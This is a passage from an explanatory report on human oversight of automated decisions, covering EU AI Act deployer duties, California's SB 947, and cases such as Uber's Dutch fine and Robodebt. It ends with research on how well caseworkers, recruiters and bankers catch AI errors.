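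The overseers' competence, training, authority and support must match the abilities that the provider built in. Article 26 does not set a minimum time per case, a qualification or a ratio of overseers to decisions. The support requirement is perhaps the most useful of the four for an overseer with too many files, because it is hard to argue that someone with no time to read them has the necessary support.

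The deployer must make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The benefits office would struggle to meet this requirement if it gave the system last year's incomes for people who had since lost their jobs.

The deployer must also monitor the system and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. Suppose several caseworkers notice that applicants with protected addresses keep getting high risk scores because the address field is empty. If the office has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that supervises the Act) without undue delay, and it must suspend use. The words "reason to consider" and "may" set a fairly low threshold, and the office does not have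 to prove that anyone has been harmed. It needs a way for a caseworker's suspicion to reach someone who can suspend the system, and it needs to keep enough caseworkers to decide applications by hand during a suspension.

A deployer that identifies a "serious incident" has a separate duty to immediately inform first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The definition includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a benefits or hiring system can count even if nobody is physically hurt.

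Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs that they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for some decisions. If an applicant receives a refusal in January and gets legal advice in September, an office that keeps logs for only six months will already have deleted the relevant one. If people can challenge an office's decisions for a year, the office would struggle to argue that six months is an appropriate period.

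A log may also leave out the most important part of the human check, which is what the overseer considered. It might show only that the system produced a score of 80 at 10.14 and that an employee pressed "confirm" at 10.16. A log like this would not have helped Uber much in the Amsterdam case. The deployer would also need notes on what the overseer considered, and Article 26 does not explicitly require them.

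Some deployers have extra or different duties. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems and may not use one that is missing from the EU database. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Banks and other financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law, and keep the logs with the documentation that this law already requires. The bank that refused the €8,000 loan would therefore do much of the AI Act's monitoring within its existing compliance department.

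### Assessing the effect on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for every high-risk category in Annex III except critical infrastructure. It also covers anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. The benefits office and the bank must therefore carry out an assessment. The recruiter's employer is exempt if it is a private company that provides no public services, even though its software is also high-risk under the Act and can keep someone out of work.

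In the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the assessment has six parts. The benefits office would describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking the provider's information into account
- how it will carry out human oversight according to the instructions
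- what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms

The fifth part makes the office think about its overseers before it depends on the software. If it expects 400 recommended refusals a week and has two caseworkers to read them, it should notice the mismatch at this stage. But an office that doesn't do the arithmetic could miss it, because Article 27 requires a description of the oversight measures without setting a standard for how many people are enough.

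Among the deployer's duties, only the sixth part of the assessment includes anything like a human review. The office has to describe its complaint arrangements there, though a phone number and a form might be enough. Article 27 does not specify who hears a complaint, how quickly they must respond or whether they can change the decision, and it does not give the applicant a right to any particular procedure.

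The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, using a template that the Commission's AI Office has to develop. It must update the assessment when something relevant changes, and in similar cases it can rely on an earlier one, including one that the provider carried out. The 2026 amendments also let it refer to, or copy from, the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR already requires for risky uses of personal data, so that it does not have to describe the same system twice. The risk is that it copies text about data security without considering other harms, such as the effect on a family that stops receiving its rent money.

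### Later dates and what applies until then

Most of these duties do not apply yet. Under the original Act, the rules for high-risk systems would have started on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. The European Union said this was because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

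| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI Act's bans on certain practices, and duty to support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people that they are interacting with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 947 | 1 July 2027 |
| Articles 14, 26 and 27 for Annex III systems, such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for Annex I systems, in products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
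| High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The later Annex I date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. For these products, the Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, if the product rules protect people at least as well.

There is also an exception for older systems. If a provider lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once someone significantly changes its design. The provider needs to have sold only one unit of that type and model before that date. A private employer could therefore buy hiring software in 2028 that first went on sale in November 2027, and have no duties under Article 26 unless the design changed significantly. Public authorities and their providers must comply by August 2030 even if the design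 stays the same. The exception protects businesses that invested under the old rules, but it also gives providers a reason to launch products before the deadline and might discourage them from making improvements large enough to count as a significant change.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, says that part of the Act already applies. The provisions that apply do little for oversight. Since February 2025, providers and deployers have had a duty concerning their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. At first they had to ensure a sufficient level as best they could. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support its development, without having to guarantee any particular level. The amendments did not weaken Article 26's requirement that overseers be trained,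 but employers do not have to meet it before December 2027.

The bans in Article 5 already apply, so the recruiter's employer may not use software that infers candidates' emotions from their faces or voices, unless it has a medical or safety reason. The same article's conditions on live biometric identification by the police also apply now. The European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026) explains the duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system. This duty has applied since August 2026, but it does not require anyone to supervise the system.

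Until December 2027, the AI Act does not oblige an ordinary deployer to appoint an overseer. Until then, the duties of a European benefits office or employer come mainly from the GDPR. Article 22 gives it a reason to involve a human in significant decisions, and the rest of the regulation requires it to assess risky uses of personal data and to be able to show that its processing is lawful and fair. National employment or administrative law may add further duties, and the AI Act lets member states keep or introduce rules that protect workers better.

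### California's rule on discipline and dismissal

California took a narrower approach. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 and three other laws on AI in the workplace. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) notes that Newsom had vetoed a similar bill, SB 7, a year earlier.

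*SB 947* (CalMatters, 2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. Employers who rely primarily on its output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluation, the personnel file, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. Employers may not use output for the decision if they cannot corroborate it or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

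Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer because she handles too few parcels an hour. A manager who signs the letter without looking at anything else has relied solely on the software and broken the law. If he checks the rota and finds that she spent the month in the aisle with the heaviest goods, the output is misleading and he cannot use it. If he was already dealing with her repeated lateness and the parcel count was a minor point, he has probably not relied primarily on the software, so the duty to corroborate does not apply.

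The boundaries between these cases are vague. Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, a law firm's note on the vetoed SB 7, pointed out that there was no clear guidance on where "primarily" ends and "solely" begins. SB 947 uses the same two words without defining them. Employers also have an incentive to describe their software as just one factor, because they then avoid both corroboration and the accompanying notice. The law partly counters this with a rule that would have helped the Uber drivers. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must show that it did not rely primarily on that system or that it followed the rules.

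But drivers like them may not be able to use it. Earlier versions of the bill protected "workers" and covered "deactivation", the usual term for closing a platform worker's account, but the final rules protect "employees" against discipline and termination. The word "deactivation" still appears in the clause on proof, apparently by mistake. Legislators also removed a worker's right to sue for damages, which leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. An employee can now request only a "meaningful, objective description" of the data the system used about her, instead of a copy of the last 12 months of her data.

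The AI Act's high-risk rules also cover recruitment, which California's SB 947 does not. But SB 947 counts tools based on statistical modelling or data analytics as automated decision systems, and it has no exception for software already in use. It will therefore apply to an old productivity tracker from 1 July 2027, five months before the EU's rules apply even to newly marketed systems.

The two laws also set different requirements for human oversight. Article 26 requires the overseer to be competent, trained and supported and to have authority, but does not specify what evidence she must consult in a given case. SB 947 specifies what the employer must do in each case but sets no requirements for the person who does it, so a junior manager with no training could corroborate a dismissal that his own boss wants. The employer must then give the employee written notice that it relied primarily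 on an automated system and that a human corroborated the system's output. The notice must name a human contact for questions, but the law gives the employee no right to have the dismissal reconsidered.

Corroboration can also be circular, because SB 947 lets a manager corroborate an output with only the data that produced it. If a faulty scanner missed a third of the packer's parcels, her score will still match the scanner's records. A manager who compares the two would discover the mistake only if he also asked her supervisor, watched her work or spoke to her, which the law does not require.

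## Who answers when oversight is missing or fails

A duty to check makes an organisation accountable only if someone outside it can later find out what the checker did and act on what they find. Under California's SB 947, an employee could receive the same letter whether their manager checked the software's figures or signed without looking.

### From a check to a consequence

Suppose a benefits office refuses a taxi driver housing benefit after its system gives him a high fraud-risk score. Nine months later, an ombudsman investigates and asks who checked the score. If the office can name the caseworker, she can ask him what he read, how many other files he had that day, and whether anyone had told him that the score is unreliable for people with irregular incomes. If the office can say only that "the team" reviewed the case, she has nobody to question. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers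 to assign oversight to natural persons, but it does not require them to record who handled which case.

The ombudsman also needs a reason that the caseworker wrote down at the time. After nine months and several thousand files, he is unlikely to remember this one, and any reason he gives now may be one he worked out later. If he wrote "March bank statement shows €1,900 from a second employer", she can check the statement, and the taxi driver can answer that the €1,900 was a loan from his sister. "Score confirmed" doesn't help her, because the caseworker could have typed it without opening the file. Language models have made written reasons weaker evidence. A system that recommends a refusal can also draft a fluent, specific reason for it, and if staff accept these drafts with one click, the office will have good reasons on file that no human used to reach the decision.

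A log shows patterns that can't be seen in any single file. It might show that the caseworker who wrote a careful-looking note on the taxi driver closed 400 files that same day, or that he has agreed with the system about every self-employed applicant since March. A useful log would include the system's recommendation, the version that produced it, the time the caseworker opened the file and his decision.

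Outsiders must also be able to find out whether a human check exists, which has been difficult in Britain. Legal Action Group's *Automated decision making* describes how the Public Law Project, a legal charity, investigated a Home Office tool that sorts cases for investigation. The charity had to file freedom-of-information requests to learn that the tool was a machine-learning algorithm and that bias in its training data was a continuing concern. The department had answered the last of these requests by October 2022. The charity did not learn until early 2023, after it had begun the formal correspondence that precedes a lawsuit, that staff had to review every "red" case manually before deciding whether to investigate. Staff had been doing so since "at least the end of 2021", more than a year earlier.

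With a name, a reason and a log, the ombudsman can establish that the refusal was wrong and how it happened. But if neither she nor anyone else can impose consequences, the office can apologise to the taxi driver and treat the next one the same way. The consequences also have to change how the office makes decisions, because paying one man his arrears costs a large office very little and may well be cheaper than hiring enough caseworkers to read the files.

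### The Dutch fine on Uber

Uber faced a much larger consequence in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined it €824,990,000. The case began with 171 French drivers, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, the body in which the EU's data protection authorities work together. The drivers complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association. The Dutch authority took the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

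The Dutch authority found that Uber's systems automatically deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. Suspected fraud or low customer ratings led to temporary deactivation, which became permanent if the low ratings persisted. Drivers could not earn anything through Uber while their accounts were blocked. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the authority found a breach of the prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR because of the "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The authority also found that Uber had breached Article 13, which sets out what an organisation must tell people when it collects their data, by not sufficiently informing drivers about the automated decisions.

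Uber called the fine disproportionate and disputed part of the facts. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, and that its policies include human reviews and ways to dispute a suspension. It also said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe because of low ratings in 2021. That number covers a single year and excludes the fraud suspensions. Uber has appealed, and by October 2026 no court had given a final decision. The European Data Protection Board says the company has stopped the violations.

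The opportunity to dispute a suspension is a weak defence against the finding under Article 22, because a later review does not turn an automated decision into a human one. A later review only helps if one of the article's exceptions allowed Uber to automate the decision. The argument about permanent deactivations depends on whether somebody looked at the drivers' ratings before Uber removed them. If Uber has names and notes from the time, it can produce them. In the 2023 Amsterdam case, Uber could point to a team in Kraków but could not show what the team had contributed. The Dutch authority has now gone further, finding no human contribution at all to the deactivations it examined.

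The fine is large enough to change how a company works. Sterling describes it as the second-largest under the GDPR, after Ireland's €1.2 billion fine on Meta in 2023, and the Dutch authority calculated it as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover. The drivers' complaint also covered information and data transfers, for which the same authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024. But the decision on the drivers' deactivations came six years after they complained in 2020. A driver whom the software blocked in 2019 gets nothing from the fine and would have to seek compensation separately.

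### Fines under the AI Act

Under Article 22, a company can be fined for leaving humans out. The AI Act will also let authorities fine a deployer that has a human in place but gives her no training or no authority. *Chapter XII*, the penalties chapter in an online edition of the amended Act, sets these upper limits:

| Breach | Highest fine |
|---|---|
| Using a practice that Article 5 bans | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
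| Breaking a deployer's duties under Article 26 | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request | €7.5 million or 1% |

Fines for breaching Article 26 are limited to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million for assigning untrained people to oversee credit decisions, while a recruitment agency with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000. The amendments of 2026 extended the lower limit to slightly larger firms, known as small mid-caps, except for banned practices. The GDPR's limits for a breach of its Article 22 are higher, at €20 million and 4%.

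When an authority sets the amount of a fine, it must consider how many people the breach affected, how serious the damage was, whether the company acted deliberately or negligently, and what technical and organisational measures it had taken. Without a decent log and written reasons, a deployer may then struggle to prove that its overseers did anything, even if they worked conscientiously.

Besides any fine, a market surveillance authority that finds a system in breach must order corrective action, to be completed within 15 working days at most, according to the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces. The authority can also demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For a benefits office with two caseworkers and 400 recommended refusals a week, an order to fix its oversight within three weeks might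 be harder to deal with than a fine.

The list of fines does not include Article 27, so the penalty for skipping the fundamental rights assessment depends on national law. Each member state also decides how far authorities can fine public bodies, and the benefits office would face no fine in a state that exempts them. One argument for an exemption is that the money would come out of the budget for benefits and go back to the same treasury. But without fines, courts, parliaments and corrective orders have to hold public bodies to the rules.

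Some cases will involve two authorities. The amending regulation, available in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive power over many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can enter premises, order a company to keep documents, and question staff and record their answers. Its power normally covers the provider, and covers a deployer only if both belong to the same group. If an employer uses a hiring tool made by a large model developer and its recruiters accept the rankings without checking them, the developer answers to the AI Office and the employer to a national authority. Each company will have an incentive to blame the other. The employer could say the tool's screen was confusing, while the developer could say nobody read the instructions.

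Article 26 does not apply to hiring, credit and benefits until December 2027, so authorities cannot yet fine anyone for breaking it in those fields. Data protection authorities will act on recruitment sooner. The European Data Protection Board's *EDPB adopts statement on review of the Republic of Korea adequacy*, from November 2026, announces a coordinated enforcement action for 2027 on tools that screen job candidates automatically. The authorities will look at the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access to one's data. Recruitment is a sensible choice because rejected candidates rarely complain. Unlike the 171 French drivers, who knew the day their accounts stopped working, candidate 212 knows only that someone else got the job. National authorities join voluntarily, so a candidate's chances of benefiting will depend partly on where the employer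 is.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran a debt-recovery scheme, known as Robodebt, that did not use machine learning. It compared the income that people on benefits had reported to the welfare agency with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. The tax figures were annual, but entitlement to benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, so the scheme divided the annual figure by 26.

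The result was about right for people with steady wages, but not for people whose income changed during the year. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose her job and claim benefits for the next 13, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging would spread her A$26,000 across all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. She would therefore appear to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while unemployed, and the agency would ask for its money back.

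Before Robodebt, a mismatch between the two sets of figures usually went to a compliance officer, who could ask the employer for payslips. The scheme shifted most of this work to the recipients. A letter told them to explain the discrepancy online, sometimes for years from which they had kept no payslips. If they didn't answer or couldn't show that the average was wrong, the system used it. Early letters did not give the compliance team's telephone number. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

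Lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned officials in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averages. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, set aside debts because an average did not prove what anyone had earned in a given fortnight. His decisions bound the department only in the cases he heard, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so almost nobody knew he had judged the method unlawful. The department did not change the scheme, and it did not appeal, which would have taken the question to a level where decisions were published.

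That lasted until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt of one recipient, Deanna Amato, was invalid. In 2021 the same court approved a class action settlement that included A$112 million in compensation. The judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The Australian Public Service Commissioner found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. The commissioner could not penalise those who had already left.

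The compliance officers would certainly have slowed the process down, but only those who obtained payslips would have seen that many debts did not exist. An officer with orders to accept the average, and no time to ring an employer, would have approved the same debts one by one. The AI Act's oversight duties would not have helped either, because they do not cover fixed formulas.

### What an official has to know

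An English legal doctrine from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside MBC*, reported in 1977, fits the missing payslips. Voters in Tameside, near Manchester, had elected a new council that wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan for comprehensive schools instead. He could do so only if the council was acting unreasonably, and the House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock said the test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

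Lawyers call this the duty of inquiry, or the Tameside duty. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* treats it as part of the common law's requirement that public decisions be rational, and considers it as a way to challenge public bodies that fail to collect the data they need. A court lets the public body choose how much to investigate, and intervenes only if no reasonable body could have thought the investigation was sufficient.

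The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* applies the duty to councils that use AI. The firm argues that a council may have difficulty defending its decision if it cannot explain where the key inputs came from, whether they were relevant or how good they were. This argument extends Tameside, where the education secretary had failed to find out enough about the schools. A council may know plenty about the applicant but too little about the tool that assessed her. The extension is small, because an official who relies on a score to decide whether a claim is fraudulent hasn't taken reasonable steps to answer that question if he doesn't know what the score measures.

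It is harder to say how much he must know. For the taxi driver's claim, he would need to know what a score of 80 means, which data went into it, and whether it works for people whose incomes vary. He doesn't need to understand the mathematics. Somebody in the authority should also know how often the score is wrong and for whom. Because the law attributes the decision to the authority, it seems reasonable to let the authority divide this knowledge among its staff, as long as the relevant part reaches the person handling the file.

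The Court of Appeal came close to this position in *Bridges* (2020), a case about South Wales Police's use of facial recognition, although it relied on public bodies' duty to consider equality rather than on *Tameside*. The force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias, and the manufacturer would not disclose its training data for commercial reasons. The court found the secrecy understandable but held that it did not relieve the police of their duty. It also held that having an officer check every match was not enough, since people also make mistakes when they compare faces. A public body that buys a system it may not inspect therefore takes a legal risk, and it would do better to negotiate access before signing the contract.

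Courts may expect officials to inquire more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, discusses a recent judgment suggesting that the home secretary has a heavier duty of inquiry in some immigration detention decisions than lawyers had thought. If judges apply the same reasoning to AI, an official who uses a risk score to detain someone will have to know more about the score than one who uses a score to schedule inspections. Asylum cases are also likely to test how much courts expect. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) applies domestic law, including the equality duty, to two Home Office tools to help civil society groups evaluate the government's use of AI.

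Automation bias makes these cases hard to prove. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) locates the problem mainly in partly automated decisions, where an official works alongside the system. A court can see that the official had a score and a file but cannot easily tell which of them persuaded him. A claimant who alleges that the official deferred to the score must therefore rely, again, on what the official wrote down.

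Judicial review has other limits. It covers public bodies, so a bank has no Tameside duty. A claimant who wins usually gets a fresh decision, which may be another refusal with better reasons. Still, the UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) expects judicial review to fill gaps between regulatory regimes in countries that have no comprehensive AI law. He thinks it could guide public bodies in advance as well as correct individual decisions, but that no single mechanism is enough. Councils can learn what to ask their suppliers from a judgment against another council, guidance that Terry Carney's unpublished decisions could not provide.

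### Blame for the person at the screen

All this assumes that responsibility passes from the caseworker to the organisation. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that it often stays with the worker. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, Elish wrote, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the reputation of those who built it.

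One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a lamp in the control room indicated only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators believed the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling. This was a serious mistake, and they received much of the blame, although the control room's designers had given them a lamp that didn't show the valve's actual position.

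In a later case, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while the safety driver was looking at her phone. American accident investigators criticised the driver, but also Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to deal with the inattention that automation encourages. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Such cases are difficult partly because the person at the end of the process has often done something wrong, as this driver had, and that is easier to prove than what the company did.

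The caseworker with 400 files is in a worse position, since he only kept up with his workload. A record with his name on every refusal makes him easy to find, but it may not include the managers who set the workload or the provider who chose the colour of the warning. A chain of accountability with only a name and a signature could therefore make the problem worse.

The GDPR fines controllers, and the AI Act fines companies and other bodies as providers or deployers, not the employees they assign to oversight. But neither law stops an employer that has paid a fine from dismissing the employee. Bovens offers a more useful way to assign responsibility when many people contribute to a failure. One of his models holds each official liable in proportion to what they personally did. Under this model, the caseworker is responsible for opening the file, and his manager is responsible for giving him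 enough time to do it.

There is still a case for holding overseers partly accountable. *Effective human oversight in Artificial Intelligence* (Jauhiainen, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that reviews the literature, concludes that people who expect to account for their work perform better, process more information and have a stronger sense of moral responsibility. The thesis did not test this on overseers, and the benefit would probably vanish for those without the means to do the job well. But the conclusion is plausible for someone who has the time and authority to disagree. It also suggests a simple improvement to the log, which is to let the caseworker mark a file "no time to read". This would protect him and embarrass the people who could fix the problem. Few managers would add this option voluntarily, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

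### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green's objection is broader, because it would hold even if nobody blamed the caseworker. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people mostly cannot do. The policies also do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed system it could not otherwise justify by pointing to the human who checks the output. Green writes that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026).

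Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing" for language about a "human in the loop" that makes a system look safer than anyone has shown it to be. They add that the law has sometimes rewarded such language. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, so companies had a reason to claim human involvement without giving details. Article 22 gives them a similar incentive, though the claim is less useful now that courts insist on proof.

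The argument that a poor check is better than none is a strong reason to keep checks in a running system, but a weak reason to approve a new one. Robodebt gives the argument some support, since even hurried officers would have issued fewer false debts than a system handling 20,000 cases a week. But Green is concerned with the earlier decision to adopt a system. If nobody had been able to invoke human oversight, the agency might have had to show that the system was good enough to use, and perhaps it could not have done so.

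Green does not want to abolish them either. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm for the decision. If it plans to rely on human oversight, it must produce evidence that the oversight works. The public and its representatives then review the justification, and the agency may adopt the system only if they approve. Under this proposal, the benefits office would give caseworkers old claims with known outcomes, some with deliberately wrong scores, and count how many of those scores they corrected. If they corrected only one in ten, the office could not present them as a safeguard. It could redesign the screen and repeat the test, find a different safeguard, or do without the system.

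The fundamental rights assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act resembles the first half of this proposal, but the office only has to describe its oversight and notify the authority. The office does not have to provide evidence that the oversight works or get anyone's approval. An amendment requiring test results would bring the Act much closer to Green's proposal without requiring a vote on every piece of software.

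A small council cannot easily run the trial Green proposes, and caseworkers who know they are in one will probably read more carefully than usual. The proposal might also hold AI to a standard that the old procedure never met, because hardly any office has tested how often its unaided staff wrongly refuse people. The trial could address this by also giving the same claims to caseworkers without the system, which would show whether the score improved on their decisions. Larger councils or a national agency could run the trial once for a widely used system and share the results, though each office would still have to check that its own caseworkers had as much time per file as those in the trial.

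## How well human checkers catch an AI system's errors

A benefits office needs to know how many of an AI system's errors its staff correct and how many correct outputs they wrongly override. Green's proposed trial would measure both by having caseworkers decide old claims with some deliberately wrong scores. Researchers have run similar experiments with benefits advisers, recruiters, bank staff and people hired online. The results are mostly worse than lawmakers who rely on human checks seem to expect, although there are signs that professionals do better at their own work than people hired online do at an unfamiliar task.

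### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine against other evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it, drawing on fields such as aviation. People overlook problems that the system has not flagged, and they act on its advice when it is wrong. In a benefits office, a caseworker might accept a forged payslip because the software did not flag it, or refuse a genuine applicant because it gave her a high risk score. People do this partly to save mental effort and partly because they think the machine is more likely to be right.

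The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, the rejection of advice that is right. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it was still more accurate than they were. A caseworker who saw that the score was wrong for one taxi driver might ignore it for the next 20 applicants, including those for whom it was right. The AI Act's duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias does not address aversion, which also leads to wrong decisions.

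### When a check reduces errors

Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. A checker catches a share *c* of those errors, but also wrongly reverses a share *f* of the correct outputs. The check removes *e* × *c* errors and adds (1 − *e*) × *f* new ones, so the total falls only if:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and 100 are wrong. A checker who catches 30% of the errors leaves 70. If she also reverses 5% of the 900 correct decisions, she adds 45 errors, bringing the total to 115, which is 15 more than if nobody had checked. Because there are nine times as many correct decisions as wrong ones, she reduces the total only if she is more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a correct one.

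Reducing errors through human checks becomes harder as systems improve. If only 10 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong, the checker has to be more than 99 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. Even if she caught all 10, reversing 5% of the other 990 would add about 50 errors. An office with an accurate system may do better to send her only the files where mistakes are likely. For example, if it sent her the files of 100 applicants with irregular incomes, and the system was wrong about 40 of them, overturning 30% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones would remove 12 errors and add three.

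The formula assumes that a decision has only two possible outcomes and that all errors are equally bad. In the first example, the system's errors might all be wrongful refusals and the checker's all wrongful payments. If the office considers a wrongful refusal twice as serious as a wrongful payment, the 30 refusals she corrects outweigh the 45 wrongful payments she causes, and the check is worth having.

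The formula also compares the check only with the system on its own. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding standard, called synergy, under which the person and the system together should do better than either would alone. An office that meets the formula's condition might still have made fewer mistakes without the system.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

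In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers varied how many of the 45 suggestions were wrong, from none to 21.

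On average, the chatbot helped caseworkers answer more questions correctly. The control group scored 49%, compared with 76% for caseworkers given the best suggestions, which were 96–100% accurate. Even caseworkers whose suggestions were only 53–73% accurate scored 57%.

The AI system's wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate, though. On the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, the control group was right 38% of the time, and a wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points. The drop was largest on easy questions, from 75% to about 30%, so many of the caseworkers who got these wrong after a wrong suggestion would presumably have answered correctly without one.

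Caseworkers also rejected good advice. When the chatbot's suggestion on one of those 35 questions was right, they answered correctly only 73% of the time. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they got about a third of the hard questions wrong. Their accuracy rose with the chatbot's until the chatbot reached about 80%, after which the gap between them widened, a pattern Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau".

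These figures allow a rough test of the condition. On the 35 questions, caseworkers answered correctly about 20% of the time when the chatbot's suggestion was wrong, and departed from about 27% of its correct suggestions. At those rates, they would reduce errors only if the chatbot were wrong on nearly six questions in ten. However, the test was unusually hard because the researchers based the questions on mistakes that government eligibility workers make and asked participants not to look anything up. A caseworker who can consult the policy manual should do better.

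The caseworkers struggled mainly because they couldn't tell good suggestions from bad. The correlation between the chatbot's actual accuracy and how accurate they thought it was was only 0.04, or practically zero. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in how often they agreed with good and bad chatbots.

### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory system

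*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train AI systems to predict who would be a good employee or borrower. The "generic" systems used gender and nationality, while the "fair" ones did not.

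The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to make 12 choices, each between two applicants. About a third decided alone, a third with a fair AI system and a third with a generic one. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose performed well. Their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, adds that participants knew which kind of system they had. The researchers had warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

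Participants followed the generic system as readily as the fair one, so the warning made no visible difference. They did not follow either system very closely. Even when the system gave one applicant a much better overall grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

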